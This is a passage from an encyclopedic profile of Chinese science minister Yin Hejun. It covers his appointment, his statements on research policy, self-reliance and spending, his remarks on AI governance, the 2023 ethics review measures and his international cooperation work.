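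Secrecy has drawn the most criticism. The commission held its first meeting without an announcement, and outsiders learned of it when the ministry mentioned a staff study session, held on 10 July 2023, on the meeting's "spirit". In the South China Morning Post's *Mystery around China's new science and tech body a sign of secrecy*, Chinese scholars defend the silence. Sun Yutao of the Dalian University of Technology said that publicity had led the United States to over-interpret earlier plans, and cited worries about espionage. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society replied in effect that secrecy feeds American suspicion and makes scientific cooperation harder.

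The ministry itself has since become more secretive. In January 2025 it gave many departments names that no longer describe their work; the Department of Basic Research, for example, became "Department I", according to MERICS's *Greater secrecy in science and tech makes China's progress harder to decipher*. Yin took charge of the ministry just as its most important decisions were moving to a body that rarely publishes them, so his part in those decisions is very hard to trace.

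### Scientists and engineers in office

Yin's appointment fits a wider pattern under Xi. In October 2022 five prominent scientists who had worked in fields such as space, nuclear science and the environment joined the Politburo, the Party's top group of about two dozen leaders. *China's new scientists* (2023), a Chatham House paper, concludes that the promotions rewarded their loyalty to Xi as well as their scientific achievements, and reflected a shift in the leadership's priorities from fast growth to resilience against outside shocks.

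The cabinet of March 2023 had a similar make-up. *China's New Leaders for Economic Governance After the Pandemic* (Zhou and Chen, 2023) calls it technocratic, with members drawn largely from science and technology. The premier and three of the four vice premiers have science or engineering degrees, according to EAI (2023), a research institute in Singapore. Yin's former colleague Ding Zhongli, a geologist, attended the Standing Committee session that appointed Yin. Ding was one of the committee's vice chairmen and had become a CAS vice president in the same month as Yin in 2008.

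The pattern only partly explains Yin's appointment. His predecessors Wan Gang and Wang Zhigang were also engineers, so having an engineer at the science ministry was not new. Unlike Yin, who was known mainly as an administrator, the five Politburo scientists had made their names in research before they entered politics.

Yin's background suited the reorganised ministry. It had kept basic research and national laboratories, which were close to his work at CAS, and he knew the ministry from his earlier term. Wang had come from a large industrial company, and much of the ministry's industrial work was being moved elsewhere. This is a plausible explanation for Yin's appointment, but the Party did not publish its reasons.

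Outside observers said little about Yin. The anonymous CAS physicist who praised his administrative experience was commenting on his appointment as Party Secretary. When Yin became minister two weeks later, news coverage focused on the defence minister's removal. The Daily Star's *China ousts defence minister* (2023) mentioned Yin only as the science ministry's Party Secretary, who would replace Wang.

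## Work and public statements as minister

Since October 2023, Yin has expressed his views publicly mainly in state media interviews, signed articles in Party publications and press conferences. Much of the wording is standard. In his August 2024 People's Daily article, he wrote that innovation acts on the economy through its all-pervading "permeability, diffusion and driving force". His *强化科技创新对高质量发展的根本支撑* (2024), printed in the same newspaper three months later, repeats the sentence. The Party also expects ministers to repeat and apply its decisions, and most of the August article covers a reform programme that the Central Committee had just adopted. Yin's choice of examples and occasional remarks about his own experience are better evidence of what he thinks.

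### Central coordination

On 5 March 2024, Yin first appeared in the "ministers' corridor", where ministers take reporters' questions during the NPC's annual session. He promised six "coordinations" (统筹), covering strategic planning, policies, major projects, research organisations, shared resources and platforms, and regional innovation. They were meant to speed up the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), the official term for concentrating government, academic and company resources on technologies that the leadership has chosen. Science and Technology Daily reported the appearance in *科技部部长阴和俊首次亮相“部长通道”* (2024).

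Yin explained the reasoning that July in Xinhua's *深入推进科技体制改革* (2024), saying that national research programmes had suffered from duplicated and scattered resources. Under a new arrangement for central research funds, national needs determine the research tasks, which determine the funding. He had expressed the same idea in an April interview, when he said that institutes, universities and leading companies should pool their resources and fight as a "large army".

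By August, Yin was listing stronger coordination in all six areas among the achievements of the 2023 reorganisation, five months after he had presented this coordination as the ministry's next step. He named no programme that the ministry had merged or closed as a result. He told Xinhua that the ministry had set up the funding arrangement on the instructions of the Central Science and Technology Commission.

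### Young scientists and research management

At the same March 2024 appearance, Yin drew on his years in research institutes to say that the training of young scientists should start "a little earlier" and be "a little looser" and broader, with closer attention to their progress. He wanted them to get to know research early, develop an interest in it, gain confidence and find a direction.

Yin said the ministry encouraged institutions to use more than half of their basic operating funds for research to support people under 35, and had made the training of young staff an important criterion in its assessments of key laboratories. It also aimed to give young people in basic and interdisciplinary research steadier funding and fewer assessments, and to free them from purchasing, expense claims and form-filling. Yin was carrying out a policy that the Party leadership and the cabinet had issued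 in 2023, though the argument from experience was his own.

His figures do not show whether the policy has worked. In March 2024 he said that people under 45 led 80% of projects funded by the National Natural Science Foundation, and he gave the same percentage in 2026. He also said in 2024 that scientists under 40 led more than 1,100 National Key R&D Program projects, over a fifth of the total. His 2026 figure for that programme, 43.3%, was for people under 45, so the two shares are not comparable.

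Yin told Xinhua in July 2024 that researchers should have more power over their technical approach, money and equipment. He supported wider use of the "lump-sum system" (包干制), which lets a team spend a grant without a detailed budget approved in advance. Other methods included open calls, which let any capable team take on a stated problem, and "horse racing", in which several teams compete on the same problem.

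The ministry handed its projects to other bodies but kept the planning, the midterm checks and the final acceptance of results. Yin wanted fewer assessments but stricter ones at project milestones, which fits his 2013 request for closer supervision of the nanotechnology programme. Scientists would have more freedom between checks, but the state would still choose most of the goals.

One idea in the August article could loosen this control. Experts would be able to recommend, under their own names, projects on which reviewers disagree. Ordinary peer review tends to reject such projects, some of which may be the most original. However, the idea comes from the Party's reform programme, and Yin did not say how much money would go to it.

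By September 2026, China was testing new ways to evaluate scientists at 123 universities and research institutes under 12 departments and local governments. Yin announced the figure at a press conference on 29 September, as Liu and Cao (2026) reported in *科技部：在123家高校和科研院所开展科技人才评价改革试点*. He also said that more than 60 universities and over 100 companies had jointly enrolled more than 20,000 postgraduate engineers. He gave no results from the evaluation trials.

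### "New quality productive forces"

Yin explained Xi Jinping's phrase "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) at length in *加强科技创新 培育发展新质生产力的新动能* (People's Daily, 2024). Marxist economics divides productive forces into workers, the tools they use and the things they work on. New quality productive forces arise when all three, and the way an economy combines them, improve sharply.

Yin argued that technology improves workers, their tools and the things they work on. Workers need more expert knowledge to operate advanced equipment, and automated factories and ports free them from harsh conditions. New materials and processes produce better tools. AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and big data add new things to work on, so production can expand into areas that did not exist before.

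He then applied the Marxist idea that "relations of production", roughly the institutions and incentives around work, must change with technology. In practice this means giving scientists a share in the inventions they make at work, letting private companies lead national research projects on equal terms with state ones, and steering investors towards young technology companies. In 2026 he added an economic reason, saying that China is moving from middle to high income and needs technology to keep raising labour productivity.

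The argument for technology-led growth is familiar and does not depend on the Marxist terms. The phrase is too broad to guide spending. Yin's examples range from smart ports to the metaverse, and it is hard to think of a new technology it would exclude.

### Self-reliance

In the November 2024 article, Yin wrote that "some countries" were building a "small yard, high fence" and forcing "decoupling" to hold back China's high-tech industry. The phrase "small yard, high fence" comes from American officials, who used it to describe strict export controls on a small set of technologies. Yin did not name the United States. He concluded that China must keep the "lifeblood" of its technology in its own hands.

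The main targets are "chokepoint" (卡脖子) technologies, which foreign suppliers can cut off. Yin's list included integrated circuits, machine tools, advanced materials, basic software and seed stocks. In a July 2026 People's Daily interview, *建设科技强国 支撑高质量发展*, he described two directions for basic research. Work "from 0 to 1" produces original discoveries, while work "from 1 to 0" starts with a technology China lacks and traces it back to the scientific principles its engineers have not mastered.

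Yin has been fairly open about the weaknesses behind this policy. He told Xinhua in 2024 that China was still not strong enough in science and that its innovation system was not efficient enough. The August article mentions relatively weak original research and dependence on others for core technologies. These admissions support his case for more money and reform, but they also make his claims of success easier to believe.

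He presents self-reliance as compatible with international cooperation. In the same articles, he calls for a research fund open to scientists worldwide, foreign access to large Chinese facilities and, possibly, an immigration system for skilled technologists. China's partners may find this combination hard to accept, since China is seeking open exchange in general but independence in the most important technologies.

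### Spending figures

Yin often cites national spending on research and development. It exceeded 3.3 trillion yuan in 2023, or 2.64% of GDP, and 3.92 trillion yuan (about $582 billion) in 2025, or 2.8%. The 2025 share was the first to exceed the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026).

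Total spending therefore rose by almost a fifth in two years. Spending on basic research grew faster, from 221.2 billion yuan to nearly 280 billion. Lu (2026) reported in *Science Minister Highlights Innovation Cultivation for Next 5 Yrs* that basic research's share of the total passed 7% for the first time in 2025, reaching 7.08%.

These totals cover spending across the whole country, including by companies, so they don't measure the ministry's budget, Yin's work or the quality of the research. The share was already rising well before he took office, from 1.98% in 2012. As evidence of results, Yin cites patents, papers and China's rise from 34th in 2012 to 10th in 2025 in the Global Innovation Index, a ranking by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

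### Tasks for 2026 to 2030

The years 2026 to 2030 are the period of China's 15th Five-Year Plan. Yin outlined his priorities on 5 March 2026, after the opening of the NPC session, and gave more detail at the September press conference. Science and Technology Daily reported four groups of national research tasks:

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Basic research | Mathematics, control of states of matter, synthetic biology, nuclear fusion, "intelligent scientist systems" |
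| Leading technologies | AI, quantum technology, biomanufacturing, integrated circuits, machine tools, exploration of space, the deep sea and the deep earth |
| Public wellbeing | Pollution control, crop and livestock breeding, food safety, new drugs, medical equipment, ageing |
| Security | Disaster warning and rescue, weather forecasting, public health, industrial safety |

In March, Yin had emphasized companies more, promising them larger tax deductions for research, a bigger role in national projects, and more sites where they could test a technology before full production. He also wants Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, each with its surrounding region, to become international innovation centres. The three regions together account for 58.8% of national research spending.

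In a September 2026 article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, summarised by TMTPost, Yin called for more funding for basic research through larger central and local budgets, stronger incentives for companies, and easier ways for private donors to set up science funds. The announcements of the four groups include no budgets or deadlines, and the groups cover most of modern science, so it is not clear what the ministry would drop if money ran short.

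### Artificial intelligence

Yin includes AI in nearly all his lists of frontier technologies, usually with quantum technology and biotechnology. He gave his fullest account of AI's value in the July 2026 interview, where he called it a "strategic technology" leading a new industrial revolution. He named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM as internationally leading Chinese models and praised the open-source ecosystem around them. He said AI, along with robots and innovative drugs, could become a new pillar of the economy.

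He also said that "AI for Science" was changing how scientists work and could speed up discoveries. In *Qiushi* he called for better computing power and data, and for more uses of AI in research. The "intelligent scientist systems" in the new plan are presumably AI systems that carry out parts of the research themselves.

Yin has said much less about risk. His clearest known statement on it comes from a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in the United States on 31 August and 1 September 2026, hosted by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Yin said that emerging technologies such as AI brought both opportunities and challenges, and that countries needed to respond to them together. He said China stressed a "people-centred" approach and AI "for good", and wanted to help other countries build AI capacity, according to the Securities Times' *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议*.

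Xi had used the same slogans six weeks earlier at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026) shows, so Yin was stating government policy at the G20. His call in July for China to help write international rules on AI, biotechnology and space also followed an established position.

Yin chaired the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations discussed cooperation on innovation, the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, and joint governance. WIPO (2025) confirms that he chaired the meeting but does not quote him. Yin also attended the 2025 Zhongguancun Forum, but there are no known remarks by him on AI safety from that event.

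The Chinese government has gone further. The chair's statement from the 2026 conference, printed in Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026), calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It asks leading companies to develop AI cautiously and put guardrails on large models, and proposes limits on what AI agents may decide for themselves. China also issued an action plan on international AI ethics at the conference, according to CCTV News' *2026世界人工智能大会推动AI全球治理从倡议驶向行动* (2026), but neither document carries Yin's name.

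Yin has made no known statement on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or on catastrophic risk from AI. The August 2024 article addresses ethics in a single clause, which calls for stronger ethics governance in science and technology. Yin may have said little partly because his deputies handle the subject, so his silence does not show that he thinks the risks are small. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister, gave the ministry's speech on AI development and governance at the China Development Forum in March 2024, and another vice minister, Qiu Yong, spoke about ethics governance at a national meeting on research supervision in June 2026.

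### The ethics review measures

The ministry's main rules on research ethics are the 2023 trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (*科技伦理审查办法（试行）*). They apply to research on people or laboratory animals, and to other work that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Universities, institutes, hospitals and companies that work in fields such as medicine and AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas.

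A committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in ethics or law, and people from outside the institution. It normally decides within 30 days, and approval requires two-thirds of the members present. For AI projects, members check that data handling follows security and privacy rules, and that algorithms and systems are fair, just, transparent, reliable and controllable. They also look at plans for emergencies and user protection. The committee reviews approved projects at least once a year.

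Seven kinds of research need a second review. Three of them involve or may involve AI: systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people could be harmed.

A company building an autonomous system of this last kind would first need its own committee's approval. It would then apply to the provincial authority or the ministry responsible for its industry, which would appoint at least five other experts. Two-thirds of them must agree before the committee can give its final approval, and follow-up reviews take place at least every six months. Projects can skip the expert review if they already need a government permit that includes ethical conditions.

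The second review gives outsiders real influence over a few risky projects, but most research depends on review by the institution's own committee. The institution is also the first to investigate its own violations. The measures include controllability as a standard but don't set a test for it. The entry on public opinion reflects a concern with social control as much as with safety.

Yin probably had little to do with writing these rules. They are dated 7 September 2023, when Wang Zhigang was still minister and Party Secretary. Ten bodies issued them with the approval of the Central Science and Technology Commission, and the ministry published them on 8 October, around the time Yin arrived. Yin was then deputy Party Secretary of CAS, one of the ten bodies, so he may have seen a draft, but there is no evidence that he worked on it.

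Yin is responsible for carrying out the measures, which took effect on 1 December 2023, five weeks after he became minister. His ministry interprets them, runs the national register of committees and sensitive projects, and can change the list of seven. Changing the list to cover newer AI risks would be a much better sign of his own priorities than the original text.

### International cooperation

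Yin met Sir Jim McDonald, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, on 10 October 2023. China's Ministry of Science and Technology posted the news almost two weeks later. In November the ministry published an initiative on international scientific cooperation, and a year later it published one on open science with the African Union, Brazil and South Africa. Yin is China's minister in Mission Innovation, an international group for clean energy research.

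In August 2026 Yin met Chile's foreign minister in Beijing and said the two countries' science strategies fit closely, according to Yicai. At the G20 meeting he held talks with ministers or representatives from Britain and Argentina. He also visited Mexico for a joint committee meeting and met Turkey's industry and technology minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır.

On 19 October 2026, Yin and the Portuguese science minister, Fernando Alexandre, signed a joint statement after the tenth meeting of their countries' science committee. They agreed to cooperate on the oceans, energy and climate, batteries and hydrogen, health and ageing, and the scientific protection of cultural heritage. The methods include researcher exchanges and joint funding, according to Yicai's *科技部部长阴和俊出席中国-葡萄牙科技合作联委会第10次会议* (2026), which gives no amounts.

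Yin did much the same work as a vice minister in 2016, with less senior counterparts. He said in 2026 that China had scientific ties with more than 160 countries and regions and had signed 120 intergovernmental agreements. Most of these ties and agreements probably predate him, as joint committees often run for decades.

### Current position

Yin was still minister and Party Secretary on 30 October 2026, when he chaired a meeting of the ministry's Party group, and no news of a replacement had appeared by early December. The group discussed a Central Committee session on Party discipline held in October. The resulting instructions included stricter research integrity and faster work on core technologies. Science and Technology Daily attributes them to "the meeting" and quotes nothing from Yin's speech.
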